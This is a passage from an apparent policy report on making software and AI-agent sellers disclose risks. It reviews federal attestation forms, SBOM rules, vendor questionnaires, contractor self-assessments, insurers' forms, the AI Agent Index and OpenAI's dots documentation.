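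A large department might have done better, and PBGC caused some of its own trouble by not training its staff for the task or writing full procedures. But other agencies are likely to have the same difficulty with leverage, as they did with SBOMs, because when an agency depends on a product, giving it up would hurt the agency more than the seller.

The audit describes no attempt to check whether sellers that signed the form actually followed the practices. Staff reviewed details such as the software version and the form's expiry date. Of the six steps from a duty to a safer product, nobody tested the second (accuracy), the scheme had trouble with the third (getting the record to the buyer), and it broke down at the fifth (the buyer acting on the record).

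Sellers also did not have to submit a new form for a new version if their development practices still matched the old form, so a change like the helpdesk update would not have required a new form.

### The plan to check the forms

In his last week in office, President Biden tried to add the missing check. His order of 16 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), justified this on the grounds that some sellers had committed to secure practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products.

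Under the plan, sellers would send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence. CISA would check every form for completeness and continuously test a sample against the evidence. A seller whose form or evidence fell short could respond. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would then publish the results of each test, naming the seller and the software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

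This would have dealt with several of PBGC's problems. One central body would have followed up on incomplete forms for every agency, and a seller that ignored it would have risked its whole federal business. Publication would also have helped buyers outside government for the first time. CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, the catalogue entry for the database that held the forms, describes access as "non-public", so a retailer could read a seller's attestation only if the seller chose to release it. However, CISA would only have compared one set of the seller's documents with another, without examining the product.

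CISA never had to start its checking programme, which was to begin 30 days after a change to the purchasing rules, the same step that had held up the 2021 order. If OMB and the council had each used all the time allowed, the council would have had until mid-June 2025 to do its part. On 6 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which struck out the subsections containing the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the new order as moving cyber-security responsibilities from the federal government to industry, or removing them altogether.

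The administration kept some kinds of disclosure through government purchasing. The same order preserved a plan to make companies that sell internet-connected consumer devices to the government put a security label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, on them by January 2027. It also left the two OMB memoranda in force, so agencies had to collect forms for seven more months, although no central body would verify them.

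### The case for withdrawal and the replies

OMB's director ended the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the scheme "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware.

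OMB's description of the scheme as "unproven" is fair, but "untested" would have been as accurate. There seems to be no published comparison of the security of products with and without attestations, nor any government-wide count of forms, extensions and waivers. OMB was best placed to supply this evidence. In M-23-16 it had committed to start collecting figures on remediation plans, extensions and waivers by June 2024, but Vought cites none. The scheme had also been running for only 19 months since the first deadline, which is a short time in which to detect a fall in break-ins.

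In comments collected in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, objected that OMB was describing practices expressly designed to improve security as unproven. His objection supports the practices more than the signed form. Secure development may well work, but the form adds to security only if some sellers changed their practices in order to sign it, and nobody appears to have measured how many did.

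The critic best placed to judge the burden of attestation is SAFECode, an industry association for secure software development. It objected that the form covered only part of NIST's framework, but it did not find attestation "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements anyway and only had to say so. The companies the policy most needed to change were those without such a programme, and they would have faced much higher costs.

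OMB and SAFECode may both be right about the burden, because they were looking at different parties. Signing took little effort for a well-run seller, but PBGC's staff, on the buyer's side, had to list products, find the right contact at each company, chase replies and match forms to an inventory. A disclosure scheme for AI agents could divide the work just as badly if it makes each customer collect and file the records.

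SAFECode also argued that a single form saved both sides work. A seller could write one attestation for the whole government, and agencies could rely on a common baseline instead of using scarce experts to write their own. If every agency now sets its own requirements, sellers will have to prepare a separate package for each, and the burden could rise. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns companies that they can no longer rely on a single federal standard. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, says it is uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own processes.

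The complaint about hardware is a reason to widen the scheme but gives little support for ending it. The complaint about uniformity is stronger, since a payroll system and a map viewer carry different risks. M-22-18 partly accounted for this by letting agencies demand more than the minimum for critical products, and M-26-05 removed that minimum.

Agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies. They may keep using the attestation form and may include a right to an SBOM in their contracts. For cloud software, M-26-05 adds that agencies should ask in the contract for an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running for customers. Similarly, a list of an agent's tools should come from the configuration the agent runs on.

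### Three other ways to compel disclosure

Lawmakers and regulators have used other means to obtain SBOMs. The strictest is section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added at the end of 2022. It covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies for permission to sell such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The FDA can refuse to accept an application without one, and the manufacturer then cannot sell the new device because the review does not begin. The FDA doesn't depend on the device, so it can refuse an application far more easily than PBGC could have given up a product.

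The US Department of Commerce took a looser approach to connected vehicles. Its rule of January 2025 bans certain vehicle software and hardware with links to China or Russia. The draft would have required carmakers and importers to file SBOMs, and similar lists for hardware, with their declarations of compliance. Under the final rule, companies still submit declarations, but they keep the supporting records themselves for ten years and produce them if the department asks. This costs everyone less and suits the enforcement of a ban, because the department mainly needs the records when it suspects a breach, but it gives buyers no information.

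The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act reaches the most products, because it covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies and keep it with the product's technical file. They must show it to a national authority that asks and gives its reasons, but they need not publish it or give it to customers. An authority can order a product off the market if it breaks the rules. On the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report actively exploited flaws applies from 11 September 2026 and most other duties, including the SBOM, from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to judge the Act by its results. The Act mostly excludes software that customers use purely as an online service, and the helpdesk assistant may well be such a service.

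Section 524B and the federal attestation scheme make the most useful comparison because both required a document from sellers but had different consequences for not providing it. Under Section 524B, one regulator can keep a medical device off the whole market, before any sale, if the manufacturer doesn't provide the document. Under the attestation scheme, dozens of agencies each had to decide whether to give up software they already used, and PBGC chose to keep it. Sellers seem most likely to provide the document when a body that doesn't need the product can withhold something they want before the sale. This is an inference from how the rules work, since comparable figures on compliance are lacking. It also concerns only whether sellers file, and a filed SBOM can still contain any of the errors that SBOM generators introduce.

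Regulators do not review most business software before it goes on sale, so few AI agents would face a review like the FDA's. The EU's approach, in which the seller prepares a record and an authority can ask for it later, is easier to extend to them. But under all three rules, the record goes to a government body or stays in the seller's files, and the seller does not have to give it to the customer. That may be enough for enforcing a ban or inspecting a device, but it would not warn the retailer with the helpdesk assistant in time.

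## Vendor questionnaires: how far the answers can be trusted

A vendor questionnaire is a list of questions that a buyer sends a seller before signing a contract, mostly about how the seller protects data and manages security. The seller writes the answers, and the buyer usually cannot independently inspect the systems they describe.

### From risk rating to renewal

Buyers don't have time to examine every product closely, so they first decide how much damage each one could do. For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), Kelso, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven US universities about how they buy software. One leader described a light review for small products with no significant data, mainly to check that attackers could not use them to reach other systems. Sellers of riskier products had to provide security plans and the results of earlier assessments.

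The buyer then chooses its questions, often from a standard set. Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which has about 300 questions. The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) covers cloud services, and many banks and other large companies use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG). Other buyers keep their own library and pick questions to suit each seller. In an example from *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026), the seller of an online HR system would get questions about privacy and access control, while a company that maintains hardware would get questions about physical access and the risk from its own staff.

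The seller returns its answers, sometimes with an outside auditor's report. The buyer's security staff read them and may meet the seller's security team about anything unclear. Then the two sides sign the contract. Contracts at the universities ran for three to five years, and Kelso and colleagues found that a university could not normally audit the product again until renewal.

### How a true answer can mislead

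Suppose the retailer's form asks, "Can staff approve sensitive actions before they take effect?" When the helpdesk assistant is first on sale, the seller truthfully answers "yes", because the assistant only drafts replies and an employee sends them. After the update, the assistant pays refunds by itself, and the setting that would hold them for approval is off. The answer "yes" is still true because the setting exists, so the form is still accurate even though the product has gone from L1 to L5 on the autonomy scale.

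The retailer had several chances to notice. It rated the product as a drafting tool, so it probably sent a short form. It asked whether approval was possible, but it needed to know whether refunds would wait for approval. Nour Eldin and colleagues make a similar distinction between asking whether a company has a written access policy and asking whether anyone regularly reviews who has access. Only the second question concerns what people do. A reviewer at the retailer would have had no reason to query a plain "yes", and the update arrived long before renewal.

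One university interviewee described the same gap for changes to a seller's own suppliers. If the seller replaced one, the university would not find out until the next evaluation unless the seller chose to mention it, because "there's no contractual trigger".

Honest answers can also be too narrow. Pen Test Partners' *Rethinking cyber insurance questions to find real risk* describes a company that tells its insurer its passwords follow a certain policy. The person filling in the form was probably thinking of the main staff login system, where this is true, not the room-booking system or the heating controls. Pen Test Partners sells security testing, so it has an interest in showing that forms are not enough, but the mistake is easy to imagine in any large organisation.

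Another problem is specific to software that acts. Kelso and colleagues point out that HECVAT, like the common audit reports, concentrates on keeping unauthorised people away from data and does not cover what authorised parties do with it. The updated assistant is an authorised party because it uses an account that the retailer's IT department created for it. The seller could give excellent answers about encryption and staff training and never have to mention refunds.

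The interviewees' worries about AI were also mainly about data. One, who wanted to let students and staff use AI tools, asked whether a seller would train its model on the university's data, where it would keep the data and whether it would share them. Those questions are sensible for a chatbot, but for an agent the form would also have to cover what the product can do without a person's approval. The interviews ended in April 2024, when few universities would have been buying agents.

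### Too many forms and too few readers

Interviewees at the universities had little faith in the answers they received. One said that sellers sometimes answer "in very ambiguous ways", and that the security office lacked the staff to check every statement. Another said that a buyer had no way to detect a lie. Some universities added penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Many purchases avoided review because departments could buy cloud software for $40 a month without going through the purchasing office. One interviewee said that large companies with few customers in education would probably refuse to fill in the form.

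Thirteen interviews can show how the process fails but not how often. Kelso and colleagues also did not compare any seller's answers with its actual practices. Their interviewees worked at universities, including some of the largest public ones in the country. A retailer with no security department would find it even harder to review 300 answers.

One state required sellers to its agencies to answer "yes" to certain questions or lose the contract, and a university there adopted five of those questions. This gave the university more leverage than it would have had alone. But every seller also knew which answer it needed to give, so the requirement works only if a false "yes" carries some risk.

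*No Silver Bullet* (Asadi, Biering and colleagues, 2025) describes the sellers' side, based on interviews with 16 people at small Danish software firms and a workshop that tested the findings with six of them. Large customers sent the firms forms with 75 to 300 questions. Many questions were similar across customers but not identical, so staff had to work through each form afresh. A firm with 20 customers sending 200 questions each would have to write 4,000 answers. The participants generally preferred certification, which many customers accept, but several could not afford it.

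Some of that effort went into questions that nobody needed answered. One participant's firm took the forms seriously and asked customers to explain questions it did not understand. Several times the customers admitted they did not know what they were asking. The participant suspected they had copied the questions from a standard because they had to send something.

A single standard form would save sellers work, but it would make it harder for buyers to learn what a particular product can do. A form that suits both a payroll system and a video-conferencing tool is unlikely to include a question about whether an incoming email can trigger a refund. Buyers can tailor their questions to the product, but sellers can then reuse fewer of their answers.

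### Defence contractors' scores

Checking the accuracy of self-reported answers requires an independent assessment of the same company. The US Department of Defense comes closest to doing this. Contractors that handle certain sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements, and they score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. Government or private assessors can then score them against the same requirements.

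In two known cases, defense contractors overstated their scores by 246 and 280 points on a scale that spans 313. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026) describes another contractor, LOGZONE, that claimed the full 110 and got −170 from government assessors. Summit 7 dates that assessment to 2020, while Petronella Tech dates it to 2024; both companies sell compliance services.

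These cases became public because the government pursued them, so they are probably among the worst. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program* reports a broader figure from John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, who said at an industry event that only 25% of the companies his agency had assessed in recent years complied with the requirements. The other 75% had not necessarily lied, since a contractor could honestly report a score of 95 and still count as non-compliant. The agency may also have picked companies it was worried about.

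For years hardly anyone checked whether the scores were accurate. The DoD Office of Inspector General found contractors that had not encrypted their workstations or had left unused accounts open, and attributed this to contracting officers who had not verified compliance. By then the department had decided to change the system. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) records that the department announced the programme in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation". According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves, many of those with more sensitive information need an accredited outside assessor every three years, and the department itself assesses the most critical. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the industry, and many had worried about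 the cost of outside assessments under the programme's first version. When the department announced a simpler version in November 2021, it estimated that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on the type.

The requirement for outside assessors was due to take effect more widely on 10 November 2026, but the Trump administration suspended it in July. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had already been assessed said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had paid an adviser or service company to help them prepare, so more than a third failed the first time despite expert help and, presumably, believing they were ready.

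Two other surveys from 2026, both from companies that sell compliance products or services to contractors, asked contractors how far they trusted their own scores. CyberSheath commissioned a survey of 302 contractors, which Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) summarises. The average score rose from +33 to +51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. The survey took place in May, two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected outside assessors in the autumn. This may have made some examine their scores more critically.

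The second survey, by Kiteworks, covered 273 contractors just after the suspension. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that 96% were confident their score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. At least 36% were therefore confident without having a current score on file.

Contractors had clearer questions and a much stronger incentive to answer accurately than most software sellers filling in a retailer's form. The requirements were the same for every contractor, the scoring scale was public, and a false score could lead to a fraud case. But a contractor has to judge the state of its whole computer network. The seller of the helpdesk assistant only has to know whether its own product can issue a refund, so a wrong answer would be harder to excuse as a mistake.

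### Insurers' forms and later claims

Cyber insurers also rely on application forms, and they later learn which customers were attacked, so in principle they could find out which answers predict attacks. Sasha Romanosky of the research institute RAND, quoted in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*, said that few seemed to do so, because insurers keep the forms and claims in separate computer systems.

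For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched customers' answers to a long self-assessment form with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. It converted every answer to "yes" or "no". For each question, it then divided the share of "no" companies that had an incident by the share of "yes" companies that had one. If 10% of the "no" group and 5% of the "yes" group had incidents, the ratio would be 2. Answers with no connection to incidents would give a ratio of about 1.

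| What the company said it did | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Used software to enforce secure settings and restore them if changed | 5.58 |
| Managed administrator rights on individual computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 |
| Aimed to repair high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Sent staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Required a second proof of identity for all remote logins | 1.25 |
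| Required it for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| Required it for the most critical data and systems | 0.84 |
| Said yes to all three questions about a second proof of identity | 1.44 |

So the answers contain information, at least for some questions, but the ratios don't show how many answers were true. If some companies wrongly answered "yes" about secure settings, their answers would probably lower the ratio, but it could still be well above 1. The highest ratio also depends on a small group, because 96% of companies answered "yes" to that question. The few that answered "no" may have had weak security in many other ways.

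The results for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, are harder to explain. Insurers had treated it as one of the most important safeguards, yet companies that said they required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that did not. Marsh McLennan concludes that the safeguard works only when a company uses it everywhere. Its method cannot show this, because the "yes" group for each question also includes the companies that used it everywhere. Alternatively, companies may have answered "yes" to questions about "all" accounts when they had left some out. Someone would have to inspect their systems to tell which explanation is right.

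Insurers have doubts about the forms. Participants in a focus group for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) complained of ambiguous answers, particularly from smaller companies, about which the form is often insurers' main evidence. One view in the group was that knowing how well a company's safeguards worked would be better than knowing which ones it had.

### Ratings from outside

Security-rating companies offer buyers an alternative that doesn't depend on the seller's word. They scan the internet for visible signs of carelessness, such as expired certificates or databases open to anyone, and turn the results into a score. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, tested whether such signs correlate with actual infections, using data the rating company BitSight collected on 36,982 organisations during 2015. One of the three worked at BitSight at the time.

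The researchers counted how many computers in each organisation belonged to a botnet, a network of infected machines under an attacker's control. The strongest sign of infection was file sharing over BitTorrent, which staff often use for pirated films and software. Its correlation with infections was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other signs, including badly configured encryption and risky services open to the internet, had correlations of 0.14 to 0.18. Together, the signs accounted for a little under half of the variation in infection rates.

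Edwards and colleagues also calculate that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee as those without, other things being equal. That figure applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee, but nine in ten of the organisations with any file sharing had fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the same formula gives about 12 times as many infections. The researchers do not argue that most of these weaknesses cause infections. An expired certificate, for example, suggests that an organisation is neglecting its security, even though the certificate itself doesn't let in a virus.

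Marsh McLennan's later analysis, *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, compared thousands of organisations with and without security incidents and found that 14 of BitSight's measures were related to those incidents. Neither study tested ratings against questionnaires, so they don't show that a buyer should replace one with the other. Ratings also leave out most of what matters about AI agents. An outside scan may reveal that the seller of the helpdesk assistant neglects its servers, but it cannot show whether the approval setting is on.

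### When software writes and reads the forms

Language models can take over much of the work for both buyers and sellers. Nour Eldin and colleagues built a system that helps buyers choose questions from a large library. It groups similar questions, asks a language model to label each group by topic and purpose, and reuses the labels for new questions that resemble the old ones. It then compares a buyer's request with the labels instead of the questions' wording. The researchers found that this brought up more suitable questions at a lower cost than having the model label every question. Real questionnaires are hard to obtain, so they generated five of their six test sets with ChatGPT. They measured how well the questions fitted the buyer's purpose and did not test whether sellers answered them more truthfully.

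Sellers can likewise use a model to draft answers from those they have given before. This would spare the Danish firms much repetition, but it could copy an outdated answer into every new form after a product has changed. Buyers would also lose one of the few clues they now have, the detail in an answer, because a model can produce it in seconds. A university interviewee told Kelso and colleagues that two-word answers suggested a seller had not taken the form seriously, while detailed ones gave "a little [bit] of a better feeling".

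A buyer could use a model to read all 300 answers and flag those that are vague or contradict each other, which the universities' staff had no time to do. But the model would not flag the seller's "yes" about approvals, because that answer is clear, consistent and true. To find the problem, it would need access to the product's settings.

### What questionnaires are good for

Buyers who distrust the answers still have reason to ask, because a questionnaire can lead to a conversation in which they learn more than the form contains. Staff at one university met with sellers' security teams to go through unclear HECVAT answers. Some of the Danish firms held meetings where they showed customers their systems and code and answered questions on the spot. In such a meeting, the retailer could ask to watch the assistant handle an incoming complaint. Small customers may not get these meetings, though,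 and participants in the Danish workshop advised firms to charge for them.

Filling in a questionnaire can also show a seller its own weaknesses. Asadi and colleagues found that firms used questionnaires as an internal audit, to see which areas needed work. One workshop participant added that firms tended to neglect the list of fixes once they had returned the form to the customer. The exercise might be especially useful for agents, because a seller that has to list every action its product can take may discover some it had not considered.

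The strongest argument for written answers is that a buyer can hold the seller to them later. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had billed the government while knowing that it did not meet the security requirements in its contracts. It admitted, among other facts, that it had put a wrong score on record, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement. The law used in that case protects government money, so a private buyer such as a retailer would have to rely on its contract. Insurance policies show how a contract can hold a party to its answers. Reed Smith's *Pressure points in cyber insurance policies revealed in litigation* (2023) describes a dispute in which an insurer funded a $4.125 million settlement for a customer and then tried to get the money back. The policy excluded losses that arose because the customer had failed "to continuously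 implement" the safeguards named in its application. The law firm warns that such a clause can exclude coverage even for customers whose answers were accurate when they gave them.

Checking answers only after something has gone wrong is also much cheaper than checking them all in advance. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), which models when insurers should audit a claim, puts the frequency of data breaches at information companies at about 0.015 and the median loss at $170,000. At that rate, an insurer with 100 such customers would investigate one or two claims instead of 100 applications. The threat of an audit can keep applicants honest, but only if the insurer can refuse to pay or recover its money. For a buyer whose data have leaked, "Your data is already gone," as one university interviewee put it, though the buyer may win compensation.

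A written answer is only as useful as the question it responds to. The retailer could not sue over the "yes" it received for the helpdesk assistant, because staff could have approved the refunds if someone had switched the setting on. It would have had a much better case if it had asked, "Can the product issue a refund that no employee has approved?", received a "no", and signed a contract requiring the seller to correct the answer before shipping any update that changed it.

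## What sellers of AI agents disclose without being made to

Sellers of AI agents publish far more about what their products can do than about how they tested them. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues gathered the public documentation of 30 agents. A disclosure duty would have to improve on what sellers already publish voluntarily.

### How the Index covered 30 agents

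The researchers used AI research tools to list 95 candidates and made the final selection themselves. To be included, an agent had to reach at least L2 on the autonomy scale, make at least three tool calls unaided, change things in its environment and handle loosely described tasks. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had at least 10,000 online searches or that its maker was worth at least $1 billion or had signed certain industry safety commitments. It had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

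The last condition rules out products built for a single job, so the helpdesk assistant would not qualify. The most similar products in the Index are 13 enterprise platforms, where businesses set up their own agents. The rest of the Index consists of 12 chat products and five agents that operate a web browser or a device.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and the ways to stop it. They used only public material, such as product documentation, published papers and terms of service. Where possible they opened accounts to look at the controls, but they did not test whether the agents behaved as described. They wrote "none found" when they found nothing, and "none" only when they had confirmed an absence. The information goes up to 31 December 2025.

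Each company had four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company whose test report the researchers had missed could have sent a link, so the lack of replies is some evidence that the blanks are correct. The evidence is weak because the request may not have reached anyone who knew the answer.

### Where the blanks are

The researchers found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 safety fields. The Index therefore has information for 44% of the safety fields and 92% of the others. The completed fields average 14 words.

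Each agent has eight safety fields, which cover guardrails, containment, the risks the company considered, its own safety tests, tests by outsiders, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents.

| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platform | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agent | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat product | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

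Enterprise platforms disclosed the least, although businesses buy them to work on their own records. Across all types, companies published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They published performance benchmark scores for nine. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and companies disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

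The totals are an imperfect measure of what sellers disclose. A blank under "known incidents" may mean that nothing has gone wrong, and the information in a completed field may not have come from the seller. Staufer and colleagues found information for only one of the eight safety fields for Manus, a Chinese-founded chat agent. They also list Manus among the eight agents with a known incident or a reported security concern, so the one completed field must be "known incidents".

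### What a completed field tells a buyer

Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. For Claude Code, the Index cites the card for Opus 4.5, a model the agent runs on, though that card does have a section on the misuse of agents. One of the paper's case studies counts only two dedicated cards. Whether a card covers the agent or only its model matters to a buyer because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and settings. The retailer can't learn from a model's card alone what will happen once the seller connects that model to the refund system.

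A dedicated card can also deal mainly with risks that a retailer doesn't face. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists SecureBio as the outside tester, and SecureBio tested the product for biological risks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* explains that the company treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The public has good reason to want such tests, but the retailer needs to know whether a stranger's email can make the agent pay out money.

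Enterprise sellers mostly offer certificates instead, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company protects data. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard. Because these certificates cover a company's practices rather than what its product can do, the seller of the helpdesk assistant could have kept all of them after the update that let the assistant issue refunds.

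Sellers documented the controls better, but with some serious gaps. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none that the researchers could find, although they can run by themselves: Alibaba MobileAgent and the enterprise platforms HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only documented options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a retailer with one faulty refund agent might have to shut down its order-tracking agent too. Twelve of the 30 either gave customers no way to monitor usage or notified them only once they had reached a limit.

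### HubSpot Breeze before and after it goes live

HubSpot's Breeze agents work inside the software it sells for marketing and customer records. A customer creates an agent by filling in the blanks in a ready-made prompt. During this step the customer also decides which actions need approval, which HubSpot requires by default. Staufer and colleagues place Breeze at L1 to L3 during setup.

The customer can then attach the agent to a trigger, such as a change in a database, after which the agent can run in the background without approval, at L5. The paper lists six other enterprise platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start from an event and finish the task with nobody involved.

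Breeze therefore requires approval by default, but its agents can also act without approval. A buyer who reads only about the default will expect a product at L4 or below. To avoid misleading buyers, HubSpot would have to state the approval rule separately for agents that a person starts and those that a trigger starts.

HubSpot's public evidence on safety is mostly about data security. The company lists its certifications and reports that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Breeze's design limits the harm it can do outside the customer's own systems, because its tools mainly reach the customer's databases and internal software. This is less reassuring for a retailer, because those databases hold the customer records it most needs to protect.

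Buyers can fill some of the gaps from other sources. G2, a software review website, has tested HubSpot's customer agent, which answers customers, checks orders and resets passwords, much like the helpdesk assistant. According to G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, the product passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 tasks and scored 69% for keeping to policy in its replies. G2 gives zero points for both missing and failed tasks, so the first figure may understate what the agent can do. Both figures mainly measure how well the agent does its job and reveal little about what else it could do with its access.

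### What sellers may disclose in private

A seller may show a serious customer much more than it publishes. HubSpot, for example, could share the PacketLabs report under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss internal tests and other safety work, so their figures measure public disclosure, not what sellers know or tell their customers.

Information that sellers give only on request helps a buyer less than a public record would. The buyer has to know what to ask for, and it can't compare products until it has started talking to each seller. Asking may not be enough either, as US federal agencies found with software bills of materials.

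The Index also favours large and well-known companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most on safety, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Smaller sellers may publish less than the Index average, or more because they have a reputation to build. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they could have missed some in other languages.

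### What model developers publish

Many sellers rent the model inside their product, so some of the information a buyer needs has to come from the model's developer. The yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large model on which others can build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), down from 58 in the 2024 edition. Changes in the companies or questions could explain part of the fall, so the low average is stronger evidence of limited disclosure than the decline is.

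xAI, which makes Grok, and the image company Midjourney each scored only 14 points on the Index. The research team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, reports that neither company shares any information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. The team concludes that disclosure currently depends on how much each company prioritises it, and that industry-wide incentives play little part. A seller that rents a model from a low-scoring company may also be unable to answer a buyer's questions about that model.

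The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This seems to conflict with the Agent Index, in which enterprise products had the most blanks. But the business-focused companies' lead was greatest on "upstream" matters, where they earned about five times as many points as the others. Those disclosures cover the resources used to build a model, not what the finished product can do.

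A company can disclose information about its model without disclosing as much about its agents, as IBM did. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists IBM among the seven developers that submitted their own reports to the Transparency Index. IBM's report covered its Granite 3.3 model. When the Agent Index closed that same month, it had recorded no documented way to stop the agents on IBM's watsonx platform.

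Even when developers publish information, it is scattered. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by the non-profit Partnership on AI of how 13 developers document the use and effects of their models after release, including incidents. The two reviewers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, which few buyers could do before choosing a helpdesk product.

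### Reading about OpenAI's dots as a buyer

Both indexes describe products from 2025. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the advertised tasks. OpenAI is one of the companies that publish most about safety, so its documents should be among the better examples of voluntary disclosure.

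OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, gives a fair idea of what a dot can do. It describes an agent with its own computer in the cloud that can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. What a dot can do in a buyer's offices depends on which apps the staff connect and whether each connection can change records or only read them, so a buyer can't judge this from the number of possible connections.

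The documents also address whether users can stop the agent, which was unclear for four products in the Agent Index. OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set "Custom Rules" and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. Because each user makes these choices individually, two employees of the same company may have dots at different autonomy levels, and the company would have to look at both to know. The safety page has a tag that tells search engines not to list it. This may be an oversight, but it makes buyers more likely to find the page through a link than through a search.

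The most useful document for a business is OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a related product, agents that employees can build for their colleagues. The overview states that a person must approve any action that can change something, unless the agent's author alters this default. It also states that the data an agent can reach depend on the permissions in the connected systems, the connectors the administrator has enabled and how the agent logs in, all of which an IT department can check. The retailer would have avoided its refund problem if the helpdesk seller had included a similar statement with the update and someone had acted on it.

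Even good documents can contradict each other. In early November, OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, still described access for large organisations as a trial that an administrator could switch on, while a newer help article said that dots would soon be on by default. Digital Matters' blog post *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) points out the conflict and follows the newer article. A customer who had read only the launch post would have thought that dots would stay off until an administrator switched them on.

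The announcements can also be hard to interpret. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) recounts reading OpenAI's email several times and struggling to see what was new, since the business's existing AI tools could already access its documents and calendar. Hoeijmakers saw the difference more clearly after trying a dot for a few days. This is one person's experience, but buyers usually have to decide without such a trial.

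### Agents that arrive in software already bought

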